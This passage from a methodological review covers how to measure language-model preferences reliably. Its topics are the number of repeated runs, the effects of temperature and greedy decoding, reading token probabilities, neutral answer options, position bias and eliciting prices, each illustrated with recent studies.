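The remaining differences come from how researchers decide that an estimate has settled. Hirschenberger and colleagues looked for the point where the error curve flattens, but a curve proportional to 1/√N has no such point. The error halves between 5 and 20 runs, between 50 and 200, and between 500 and 2,000. These three stretches of the curve have the same shape when the axes are rescaled to fit, so where the curve seems to flatten depends on how far the horizontal axis extends. Fifty runs are still a reasonable choice for readability, but because they give a 95% margin of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, not because of the curve's shape.

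A significance test may look more objective. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, used one to arrive at 190 repeats. They had six models answer as an American, a Mexican or a Chilean and rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions in four situations. To set the number of repeats, they chose a prompt about feeling close to others after doing poorly on an important test, expecting the mismatch to produce varied answers. They collected 300 answers per model and persona, leaving out one model, and proceeded as follows:

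1. For every size from 10 to 200, in steps of ten, they drew two subsamples of that size from the pool.
2. They compared the two with a Mann–Whitney test, which detects whether the ratings in one group tend to be higher than in the other.
3. They made 20 such comparisons at each size and defined the threshold as the smallest size at which all 20 p-values exceeded 0.05.

The threshold averaged 190 across models and personas. The main experiment then used 190 repeats of every prompt, for a total of 164,160 answers.

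This procedure cannot show how many repeats are enough. Both subsamples come from the same pool, so there is no real difference to find, and a test at the 5% level will give a false positive about 5% of the time at any subsample size. Small subsamples differ more from each other than large ones, but the test also requires a larger difference between them for significance. The chance that all 20 comparisons find no significant difference is therefore 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, at every size from 10 to 200. Ties between ratings can raise this chance somewhat in small samples, which makes them look more stable.

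Applied literally, the rule would have stopped at a size of 50 or below in about 89% of searches, because all 20 comparisons would have passed. It would have stopped at exactly 190 in about one search in 8,000. A threshold of 190 makes more sense if Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked for the size beyond which significant differences no longer appeared. Chance alone would then put the threshold, where there is one, near the top of the range, at about 194 on average if the range ended at 200 and near 394 if it ended at 400.

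The choice of prompt raises another doubt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that in the main experiment, models with the American persona gave all positive emotions the same rating in every repeat when the situation was a personal failure. The prompt used to set the number of repeats was one of these cases. Subsamples of identical answers never differ, so ten repeats should have passed the test for this persona. None of this makes 190 repeats too few, since that number estimates the share of any one rating to within about 7 percentage points and is close to the roughly 200 people per country in the human benchmark study.

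Libovický's tolerance of 0.005 is more informative than either of these criteria, because readers can compare it with the distances of 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. But it measures how close a subsample's estimate is to the full pool's estimate, not to the true value. As a subsample drawn without replacement grows, it shares more of its answers with the pool, so the two estimates have to converge even if the pool is too small.

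This is a particular concern with small pools, such as the pools of ten in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The study used a *Q-sort*, in which a respondent sorts statements into columns of fixed size, from highest to lowest priority, and so cannot rate everything as important. Each of twelve models ranked 140 moral statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and a fixed rule divided each ranking into nine columns. Thirty-five people sorted the same statements. Zheng and colleagues calculated two scores for how closely the relations among the statements in a model's sorts resemble those in the human sorts.

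With subsamples of three runs, the two scores had median standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.026. Zheng and colleagues call this "already fairly stable" and conclude that later studies could use fewer than ten runs. But the second score, a rank correlation, ranged only from −0.04 to 0.18 across models and temperatures. With three runs each, two models with typical noise would have to differ by about 0.07 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, and many pairs differ by less.

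Three runs are also mathematically too few for the scores, which depend on the three main directions in which a model's sorts vary from run to run. Three sorts can vary around their average in only two directions. Zheng and colleagues leave the scores undefined for this reason in a separate test with three runs per prompt, yet they report them for subsamples of three. The next size they report, five runs, avoids the problem. Three models returned the same ranking every time at one or both temperatures, so no number of runs would have produced a score for them at those temperatures.

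### What stability over repeats leaves out

In a separate test of wording, Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1 and averaged three rankings per wording. The averages for different wordings correlated at 0.10 at temperature 0 and at 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

Sampling noise explains only part of this disagreement. Two single runs of GPT-5.1 on the same prompt correlated at about 0.48. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of its parts, gives an expected correlation of about 0.74 between two averages of three runs. The correlations between paraphrases were far lower, and if both wordings are equally noisy, removing all the sampling noise would raise them only to about 0.13 and 0.41.

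A researcher who uses only one wording can't tell how much the ranking depends on it. By the same formula, the average of ten runs should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of ten more, so the ranking would look stable. But a different wording could produce an equally stable ranking that bears little resemblance to the first. This evidence comes from one small check on the model whose runs agreed least with one another, out of 12 models, and ranking 140 statements at once may be unusually sensitive to wording. Rewording had little effect when Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairwise choices.

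Repeatability doesn't establish accuracy either. On the image with 5,000 runs, Claude's scores for order were about as consistent as its scores for readability. But across 98 images, its order scores correlated at 0.12 with the average of four human raters' scores, while each rater's scores correlated at 0.40, on average, with the mean of the other three.

### A stopping rule based on a margin of error

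A defensible number of repeats starts from the precision that the conclusion requires. The researcher can proceed in four steps:

1. Before collecting data, name the quantity to estimate and the largest acceptable margin of error, m. If the study will compare two models that might differ by 0.2 points, for instance, a margin of 0.2 on each is too wide.
2. Run a pilot of 20 to 30 repeats and calculate the standard deviation of the answers, s.
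3. Calculate n = (1.96 · s/m)², round up, and collect the remaining answers.
4. Recalculate the margin from all the answers. If it is still wider than m, collect more. Report the number of repeats, the standard deviation and the final margin.

The same rule gives very different numbers for different questions:

| Quantity | Standard deviation of one answer | Margin | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of the tested lecture board | 0.34 | 0.25 points | 8 |
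| Readability of the tested lecture board | 0.34 | 0.1 points | 45 |
| Visual elements of the same board | 0.51 | 0.1 points | 100 |
| Forced choice, 90–10 split | 0.30 | 5 percentage points | 139 |
| Forced choice, 50–50 split | 0.50 | 5 percentage points | 385 |

For very small n, such as the 8 in the first row, the pilot already provides more answers than the rule requires. Estimating a difference between two conditions with the same margin takes twice as many repeats per condition, because the difference includes the noise from both.

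If every answer in a pilot is the same, the rule gives zero repeats, so it needs a safeguard. After n identical answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of any other answer is about 3/n. That limit is roughly 10% after 30 identical answers and 5% after about 60.

Researchers should also avoid stopping as soon as a preference becomes statistically significant. If a model is equally likely to choose either option and the researcher tests the result at ten evenly spaced points during data collection, at least one test will be significant about 19% of the time, not 5%. Unless the split is very lopsided, stopping when the margin of error reaches a size fixed in advance largely avoids this problem, because the width of the interval does not depend on which option is ahead.

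When the target is an average over wordings, n must be the number of wordings. The researcher calculates s from the average answer to each wording and applies the same formula. In the earlier example of the money and the car, these averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 even with unlimited repeats, so a margin of 5 percentage points requires 62 independent wordings.

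## Experiments with temperature and with reading answer probabilities directly

Repeating a question more times brings the observed share of each answer closer to the probability that the model gives that answer, but this probability depends on the temperature. A thousand calls at temperature 0.5 and a thousand at 1.0 can produce precise but different estimates.

### How temperature changes a choice share

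At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score/T) / Σ exp(score/T), where the sum covers all tokens.

If only "A" and "B" have a real chance of coming next, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)), where gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature.

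| Temperature | Leader's share, gap of 1 | Leader's share, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 51% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 55% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Since dividing by zero is undefined, software handles a temperature of 0 by always choosing the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*. The bottom row shows that this makes a near-tie look as certain as a clear preference.

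The loss also distorts comparisons between conditions. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a model choosing between Pampers and Huggies diapers. Under greedy decoding, a price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51 changes every answer, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 changes none.

When the answer is a single token, the gap in value between two options in the Bradley–Terry model equals their score gap divided by the temperature T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every gap without changing the order of the options. A researcher can recover the odds at T = 1 by raising the observed odds to the power T. For example, a share of 88% at T = 0.5 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the square root of that is 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Exchange rates between goods should also stay the same when the temperature changes, because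 they depend on ratios of fitted values.

This scaling no longer holds once results are averaged over both orders of the options. Suppose the money scores 0.3 higher than the car on content, and whichever option comes first gains a further 1. At T = 1, the model picks the money 79% of the time when it comes first and 33% when it comes second, an average of 56%. Greedy decoding always picks the first option, so the average is 50% and the preference disappears. If the two numbers are swapped, so that content counts for 1 and position for 0.3, the average is 73% at T = 1 and 100% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding makes a weak preference look like indifference when position has the larger effect, and like certainty when content does.

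### Experiments that change only the temperature

Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o whether it would buy Pampers at 31 cents each, Huggies at 30 cents, or neither. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.8. Below 1, the model's choices overstated the share of Pampers, the leading option. Above 1, the shares became more even, and beyond 1.8 the answers became nonsense. A researcher who lowers the temperature to reduce noise therefore also changes the average answer.

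Low temperatures can distort effect sizes even more than shares. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 psychology experiments on four models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, with 1,000 responses for each set-up. The experiments came from Many Labs 2, which had repeated them with thousands of people. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes were above 4, the largest being 21.6, while no effect in the human data exceeded 2. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

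The standard effect size divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation of the answers, so the same difference gives a larger effect size when answers vary less. Suppose one framing gives option A a lead of 0.25 in score and another gives option B the same lead. By the formula for temperature, at T = 1 the model picks A 56% of the time under the first framing and 44% under the second, and the effect size is 0.25. At T = 0.1, the shares are 92% and 8%, and the effect size is 3.2. If A instead leads by 0.5 under one framing and by 1 under the other, the same change of temperature cuts the effect size from 0.23 to 0.11, because A wins nearly every time under both. Low temperature therefore exaggerates a framing effect when the framing changes which option leads, and can hide it when the same option leads under both framings.

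At high temperatures, models can give too many unusable answers. Saynova and colleagues dropped an experiment when a model failed to give a permitted answer in 20% of its responses. At a temperature of 1.5, this rule and some refusals left only five of the 14 experiments each for Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026). The researchers gave models the profiles of more than 10,000 Europeans, had them answer questions about artificial intelligence as each person, and combined the answers into three indices on a scale from 1 to 4. They generated the main samples at a temperature of 0.5, then repeated the whole exercise at 0.2 and 1.0 with three of the four models, leaving out Claude because of the cost. No index average moved by more than about 0.02 points.

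The scores of individual simulated people were less stable, and their correlations with the scores at temperature 0.5 ranged from 0.838 to 0.970. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues report no second run at 0.5, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from temperature and how much would appear between any two runs. Variation between runs probably explains a good part of it. Gemini had the lowest correlation, 0.838 at temperature 1.0, but its correlation on the same index was only slightly higher at 0.2, at 0.854. If temperature were the main cause, we would expect the scores at 0.2 to agree with those at 0.5 noticeably better than the scores at 1.0 do.

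These results are compatible with those from the diaper study. Temperature has little effect when one answer already dominates, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out over thousands of profiles and several questions. Neither applies to a single forced choice between two closely matched outcomes, so stable survey averages are weak evidence that a preference study can ignore temperature.

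### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling answers

Sampling a model hundreds of times to estimate the probability of an answer is roundabout, because the model computes that probability on every call. Some providers return it on request, usually as a logarithm called a *logprob*. If the answer is the first token, one call can show, for example, that "A" has a probability of 0.7.

Chat models often write a few words before they commit themselves, and Sun and Zhang developed a measure that allows for this. A typical answer in their study began "I would choose", followed by the brand. They look for the first token that settles the choice, such as the "P" of Pampers, and read off the probabilities of all the options at that position. Dividing each by their sum gives what they call *model belief*:

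b(j) = P(j) / Σ P(k), where the sum covers all the options k.

Sun and Zhang call the option that the model names *model choice*. Model belief varies between runs because the words before the brand vary, so the researcher averages it over several runs. Sun and Zhang prove that this average approaches the same value as the share of sampled choices, provided that the temperature is 1 and the sampler may draw any token. This holds because, once the opening words are fixed, the chance of choosing option j is exactly b(j), the probability that model belief gives to j.

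Belief needs fewer runs because it leaves out the last random draw. The variance of a sampled choice splits into two parts:

variance of choice = variance of belief + average of b(1 − b).

The second term is the noise from drawing one option when the probabilities are already known. In Sun and Zhang's main experiment, GPT-4o chose 1,000 times at each of 16 Pampers prices, from 25 to 40 cents. The variance averaged 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for belief, so about 96% of the noise in the choices came from the draw. Choices would need about 24 times as many runs as belief to reach the same precision.

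The reduction in runs was similar for price sensitivity, the rate at which demand falls as the price rises. Getting within 10% of the full-sample estimate with 95% confidence took 5 runs per price with belief and 93 with choices. Getting within 5% took 16 with belief and 383 with choices. With a single run per price, the average estimate was −0.468 from belief and −8.754 from choices, compared with a full-sample value of −0.463. The estimate from choices is probably so extreme because one choice per price often produces a clean switch from one brand to the other, and the curve that best fits a clean switch is infinitely steep.

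Sun and Zhang's benchmark is GPT-4o's own behaviour over many runs, which is the right benchmark for measuring a model's preferences but doesn't show how real shoppers behave. The factor of about 20 comes from one model and one product.

The same idea works for ratings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when models rate words on qualities such as familiarity. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 4.3. Greedy decoding would return 4, and would still do so if the probabilities of 3 and 5 were swapped.

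### When probabilities are unavailable or misleading

Researchers can't get these probabilities from many of the models they most want to study. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, quotes Microsoft's documentation, which lists both logprobs and temperature as unsupported for the reasoning models on its platform. Providers that do return probabilities may return them for only the most likely tokens. OpenAI returned at most 20 per position when Sun and Zhang collected their data.

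Reasoning before the answer causes a deeper problem, because the reasoning may settle the choice. Suppose that a model reasons its way to choosing the money in 70% of runs and the car in the rest, and then gives its conclusion a probability of 99%. Any single reading shows near-certainty, even though the choice varies between runs. Averaging the readings over many runs gives the right share, but the final draw adds so little noise that reading the probability needs only about 5% fewer calls than sampling answers. Sun and Zhang accept that reasoning models are harder to measure in this way. Asking for the decision first makes the answer token easier to find, but the model then chooses without the reasoning that its choice would have depended on.

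Reading the wrong token is an easier mistake to avoid. In the diaper study, the token that revealed the choice came sixth on average, and a script that looked only at the first token would mostly have found the "I" of "I would choose". Such a script can still produce a plausible number. If "A" has a probability of 0.02 at the first position, "B" has 0.01 and "I" has the remaining 0.97, dividing by the sum for "A" and "B" gives a 67% preference for A. That figure describes only the 3% of runs in which the answer starts with "A" or "B", and the other 97% may favor B. The same option can also begin with different tokens. GPT-4o sometimes started the brand name with "P" and sometimes with "Pamp", so the probabilities of both count toward that brand. Comparing the readings with a few dozen complete answers at temperature 1 would expose either error.

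### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

In theory, greedy decoding (temperature 0) returns the same text every time. Conde and colleagues warn that many commercial models don't do this, although two sets of answers will usually correlate highly. Sun and Zhang also found that GPT-4o's model belief varied between runs at temperature 0.

Neither study establishes the cause. Conde and colleagues suggest that it may be how providers divide the work among graphics processors. A plausible mechanism is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order of addition, and that order may change when a busy server processes several users' requests together. Such a small difference can change which token ranks first only when the top scores are almost equal. If this is the cause, greedy answers are least reproducible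 where the preference is weakest. When the model reasons before answering, one changed word early on can also change the rest of the text.

Researchers should repeat greedy calls a few times to check whether the answer is stable on the provider's servers. The repeats don't measure the strength of the preference, because the variation comes from the hardware and software, not from the model's probabilities.

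### Models that ignore or refuse the setting

Researchers can't set the temperature for a growing number of models. Some models accept only their default value, and others silently ignore the setting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested how far 205 models could count. They repeated the test several times on ten models, nine of which offered no control over temperature.

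A temperature setting that is silently ignored is more dangerous than one that causes an error, because the request succeeds and the researcher records a temperature that the model never used. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident*, setting a temperature for its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect. The paper's experiment used a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many providers, which also silently dropped temperature settings for OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenRouter, another gateway, lists temperature as unsupported and ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. This is a recent change, since in 2025 Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top_p (a related setting that excludes improbable tokens), though not both.

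Google lets users change the temperature of its Gemini 3 models but recommends leaving it at 1.0, warning that lower values may harm performance on complex tasks. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports a test of this advice on physics questions that Gemini 3 models had first answered at 0.7. At 1.0, the performance gap between the smaller and the larger model shrank but remained, and the hardest questions stayed hard. The comparison isolates the effect of temperature only for the smaller model, because Google had withdrawn the larger one and the second run used its successor.

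Studies of many models can mix temperatures even when they request the same one from every model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested 0.7 from all 37 of their models, but Claude Opus 4.7 and the GPT-5 family ran at their defaults. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 throughout, but two of the OpenAI models accepted only 1.0, Kimi K2.5 has a fixed temperature according to its developer, and the gateway didn't report which value it had applied. Both papers disclose these exceptions, which affect how their results should be read. If two models had the same score gap of 1, the first running at 0.5 and the second at 1.0, the first would choose the leading option 88% of the time and the second 73%. A reader who assumed equal temperatures would wrongly conclude that the first model had the stronger preference.

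Even when every provider applies the temperature setting, the same value may not produce the same amount of randomness, because providers implement temperature on their own scales, as D'Ecclesiis and colleagues point out. Comparing which option models choose most often is therefore safer than comparing how often they choose it. To check whether a provider applies the setting, a researcher can take a question that splits a model's answers about evenly at 1.0 and ask it 20 times at 0. If the answers still split about evenly, the setting probably has no effect.

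### Greedy decoding or the deployment default

Researchers usually justify greedy decoding by its reproducibility. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses temperature 0 for this reason with every model that allows it. Greedy decoding also takes fewer queries, because it removes nearly all the noise that repeated queries would otherwise have to average out. It suits questions with one correct answer, such as Dai and Fan's counting task, and questions about which of two options a model ranks higher in a given prompt.

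Greedy decoding suits a preference study less well, because the strength of a preference is usually part of the result. Trying many wordings restores some of the lost information, but it measures the share of wordings under which an option leads, not the option's average probability. If a model picks the money with probability 90% under half the wordings and 60% under the other half, the average probability is 75%, but greedy decoding gives 100%.

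When a model reasons before answering, greedy decoding can select the option that the model chooses less often when sampled. Suppose a model must choose between a car and a sum of money, and begins its reasoning in one of three ways. With probability 0.4 it starts from how flexible money is, and then chooses the money. With probability 0.3 it starts from the daily commute and with probability 0.3 from the car's resale value, and in both cases it chooses the car. Over many samples at temperature 1, the model chooses the car 60% of the time, but greedy decoding follows the most likely opening and chooses the money every time.

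The argument for using the deployment default temperature is that it shows the model as people normally use it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a study that left the temperature unset for this reason. The paper also notes that providers may not publish their defaults and may change them without notice, so nobody can repeat the measurement exactly. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classifies an unset temperature as a programming fault because defaults differ between providers and over time.

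The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Explicitly setting the temperature to 1.0 answers the objection to leaving it unset, and 1.0 is both the fixed value for OpenAI's reasoning models and the value Google recommends for Gemini 3. At 1.0, sampled choices also match the model's own probabilities, provided that no other setting excludes improbable tokens. For predicting how a product behaves, the right temperature is the one the product uses. Greedy decoding is still useful as a quick check on which option leads, but a 100% share obtained with it is not evidence of a strong preference.

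## Experiments that change the answer format

Researchers choose which answers a model may give, as well as the sampling settings that affect how often it gives each one. A question comparing $3,000 with a car can require a letter, offer "equal" as a third option, allow free text or ask for a price. Depending on the format, the same model can seem to have a firm preference, a slight one or none.

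### Letting a model answer "equal" or "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how neutral options affect the match between *stated preferences* (what a model says it prefers in general) and *revealed preferences* (what it chooses in a concrete case). They asked 24 models about 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. The values came from an earlier benchmark, where they were drawn from the principles Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

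For the stated preferences, Mahajan and colleagues paired every value with every other in both orders, which makes 240 ordered pairs. They used five wordings for each pair, for a total of 1,200 prompts per model. One wording asks which of two values "should generally take priority" when they are in tension. For the revealed preferences, the models faced 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one dilemma, the model is in charge of monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. Mahajan and colleagues then used Elo ratings to rank the values from these results.

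Both parts had a forced-choice version and a version that added "equal" and "it depends" as options. Mahajan and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies into categories, and left neutral replies out of the rankings.

Given the option, models answered between 48.2% and 100% of the stated questions neutrally. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action, while the Mistral 3 8B models were neutral nearly every time. The match between the two rankings depended heavily on which part allowed neutral answers:

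| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the second arrangement, more capable models also tended to show a better match (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but the other two arrangements showed no such trend. A researcher could therefore report that capable models do or don't act on their stated values, depending on the format.

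Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to the neutral answers, which filter out comparisons on which a model has no firm view. The firm views that remain, they say, carry over to the dilemmas. This is plausible, but part of the rise may come from better questions. The forced baseline reproduces the earlier benchmark's method, whose questions varied more in wording, while the five new wordings were written to be symmetrical.

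The collapse in the third arrangement is harder to interpret because so little data remains. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 stated prompts, so a model that is neutral 90% of the time leaves about 15 usable answers per value. Mahajan and colleagues excluded a model only if more than 99% of its answers were neutral, and at 99% only 12 answers would remain to rank all 16 values. The stated ranking also uses each value's win rate, which ignores the strength of its opponents. A value that beats the two weakest values and draws with all the others has a win rate of 100%, so it ranks above a value that beats twelve others and loses to one. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a model's choices contradict its stated values, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this arrangement.

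They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions for the dilemmas. A few small models then matched their rankings slightly better, but many models did worse, including those in the Claude family.

### Indifference or evasion

A neutral answer can mean that the model leans neither way, that its choice would vary with the circumstances, or that it does lean one way but evades the question because it was trained not to take sides. "It depends" is a sensible reply to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, but it is less convincing when the question is a dilemma in which the circumstances are already given.

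Tests of social bias support the second reading. When *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral option, models used it, but the split among their remaining answers rarely moved by more than 5 percentage points. Models that abstained often were not reliably less biased when they answered. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from different kinds of sources and added the option "Can't be answered". Eleven of the models ranked the sources exactly as they had under forced choice. At least in these two cases, forced choice had not created the preference.

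Models also differ in how readily they use a neutral option when it is plainly correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on selection problems that included "none of the above" as an answer. When no listed option was a solution, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% of the time. No model chose it when a solution existed. A low neutral rate can therefore reflect a reluctance to abstain, so ranking models by neutral rate doesn't rank them by strength of preference. The position of the neutral options may also matter, because all of Mahajan and colleagues' prompts with neutral options list "equal" third and "it depends" last, and a habit of choosing late options would raise the neutral rate.

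Two follow-up questions can help separate the readings. The researcher can present the same pair again as a forced choice, in fresh calls and in both orders. A model that was evading the question should favour the same outcome in both orders, while an indifferent one should show no preference on average across the two orders. The researcher can also improve one option slightly. If the model values $3,000 and the car exactly equally, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. A model that still answers "equal" treats the two as only roughly comparable, at best, or is declining to choose.

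### How a habit of picking one position imitates a preference

A model that always answers "A" seems to prefer whatever the researcher most often lists as A. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in a published study by Takemoto, which asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The program that wrote the scenarios had not balanced which group each case spared. "Case 1" spared the pets in 6,278 of the 8,317 scenarios that set people against pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor pets 75% of the time, and one that always answered "Case 2" would appear to favor people just as often.

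Llama 2 7B behaved much like this. With the original labels, it chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", its valid answers were almost always "(B)", and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. They then rebuilt the scenarios so that each attribute appeared equally often in both positions. Two versions of OLMo chose "Case 2" in 96% and 99% of these scenarios, and most of their apparent preferences were close to zero, as expected for a model that ignores the content.

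A model may habitually choose a particular label or a particular position, and changing one at a time shows which. Oh and Demberg swapped the labels but kept the scenarios in place, then in a separate test swapped the scenarios but kept the labels in place. The table compares the share of answers that switched to the other scenario with the share expected under each of three pure strategies.

| Change | Follows content | Follows position | Follows label | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
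|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 37% |
| Scenarios swapped | 0% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 19% |

Mistral 7B's answers fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. A model that follows a label would have switched scenarios when the labels moved, and Mistral 7B rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B mostly followed the content, although listing "Case 2" before "Case 1" disrupted this more than swapping the scenarios did.

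Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in at most 1.3%. Some of this inconsistency comes from random sampling rather than the change in format. Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6, and if a model chooses one option with probability 0.7, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 42% of the time. Measuring the effect of format therefore requires comparing the flip rate with a baseline from repeats of the unchanged prompt.

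Researchers disagree about whether labels or positions matter more. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence for labels from one examination benchmark, where removing the letters cut an index of uneven answers from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon 7B. Removing the letters would not help if the bias came only from position. A preference study can usually avoid the question by presenting the options in both orders, which cancels a constant bias of either kind as long as the letters stay in place while the options swap.

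Asking a model to reason before it answers reduces position bias, but it doesn't replace presenting the options in both orders. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), asking models to think step by step made accuracy on multiple-choice questions depend much less on the right answer's position for almost all models. *GYROval* notes that such prompting doesn't eliminate the bias.

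### Order effects in recent models, and what averaging hides

The order of the options usually affects larger and newer models less. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotel rooms at temperature 0, presenting every choice in both orders. Five small open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, chose the first-listed room at least 88% of the time, whatever the rooms were like. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the rooms, but some still favored one position. The Qwen3 models in this group chose the first-listed room only about 20% of the time, and Mistral-Nemo 12B chose it 81% of the time.

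The direction of order bias can change with the question format, even within one recent model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, with GPT-5 mini the one clear exception. The model favoured the first-listed answer by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words, but favoured the last-listed answer by 12.9 points under forced choice and by 23.3 points in yes/no questions. A correction estimated from the restated views would therefore increase the error in the other two formats.

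*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated in choices between options of nearly equal utility. The average bias over all pairs therefore understates the bias for close pairs, which determine the details of a ranking.

Counting how often a model picks each letter can miss answers that depend on the order of the options. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the imbalance between letters equals the share of questions on which the choice changes with the order, multiplied by the skew of the letters within those questions. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs in both orders and chooses the same outcome both times in 60 of them. In the other 40, it repeats the letter. If that letter is always A, A makes up 70% of all answers. If it is A in 20 pairs and B in 20, each letter makes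 up 50%, and the count shows no bias. In both cases, the choice changes with the order in 40% of the pairs.

Averaging over the two orders gives each of those 40 pairs a score of 50%, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. At temperature 0, however, a real preference would also score 50% if the position effect were stronger. An even split was also misleading for Qwen3 0.6B, one of Kireyev's small models. At a temperature of 0.7, it chose the first-listed room 52.2% of the time, down from 98.5%, but its choices still had almost no relation to price or quality. Reporting the share for each order separately shows whether an average of 50% comes from two even splits or from two opposite extremes.

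### Choosing and pricing

A choice shows which option a model prefers, and prices also show by how much, on a scale that allows comparison with other items. Researchers can infer prices from choices or ask for them directly.

Kireyev inferred them. A logistic regression estimated how strongly each model's choices depended on the logarithm of the price and on the hotel's review score, with a separate term for position. The value of one extra review point for a room that costs $250 is then

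(weight of review score / weight of log price) × $250.

A model that chooses more decisively has larger weights for both attributes, and taking their ratio removes this difference. The value of a review point was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. These amounts depend on the answer format. Kireyev asked six models to reason before giving the letter. Five completed this test, and the value of a review point fell in all five, from $1,020 to $147 in Phi-4 Mini. The models kept a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 in every format tested. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also infers prices from hotel choices and reports that they vary widely across paraphrases. Dollar values from choices are therefore better for comparing models within one format than for stating what a feature is worth to a model.

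Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for prices directly and tested whether the answers were consistent with each other. The models read a short description of a person's wishes, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and estimated what flights, apartments or hotel rooms were worth to that person. The study therefore concerns the models' judgements about someone else, not the models' own preferences. It used item questions, which ask for the most the person would pay for one item, and pair questions, which present two items with their prices and ask how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

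If each item has a single dollar value, and the benefit of buying it is that value minus its price, then either question can be worked out from the other. An invented example shows how they can conflict:

1. Flight A costs $220 and flight B, which is faster, costs $360. In response to item questions, the model says that the person would pay up to $300 for A and $420 for B.
2. The benefit is $80 for A and $60 for B, so A is the better offer by $20. The answer to the pair question should be −$20, because B would have to become $20 cheaper.
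3. Instead, the model answers +$35, which means that B would still be worth choosing if it cost up to $35 more.

The answers are inconsistent by $55, or 19% of the average price, and they imply preferences for different flights. The best compromise is to value A at about $282 and B at about $438, which differs from each of the three answers by about $18. Repeating the questions more times would not help if these were already the model's average answers.

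Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. They compared pair questions with item questions, as in the example, in 48 cases per model. In another 96 cases, they compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers, each comparing one of those offers with the same intermediate offer. A comparison failed when the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement excluded zero. They counted a comparison as a reversal when the two estimates significantly favoured opposite offers.

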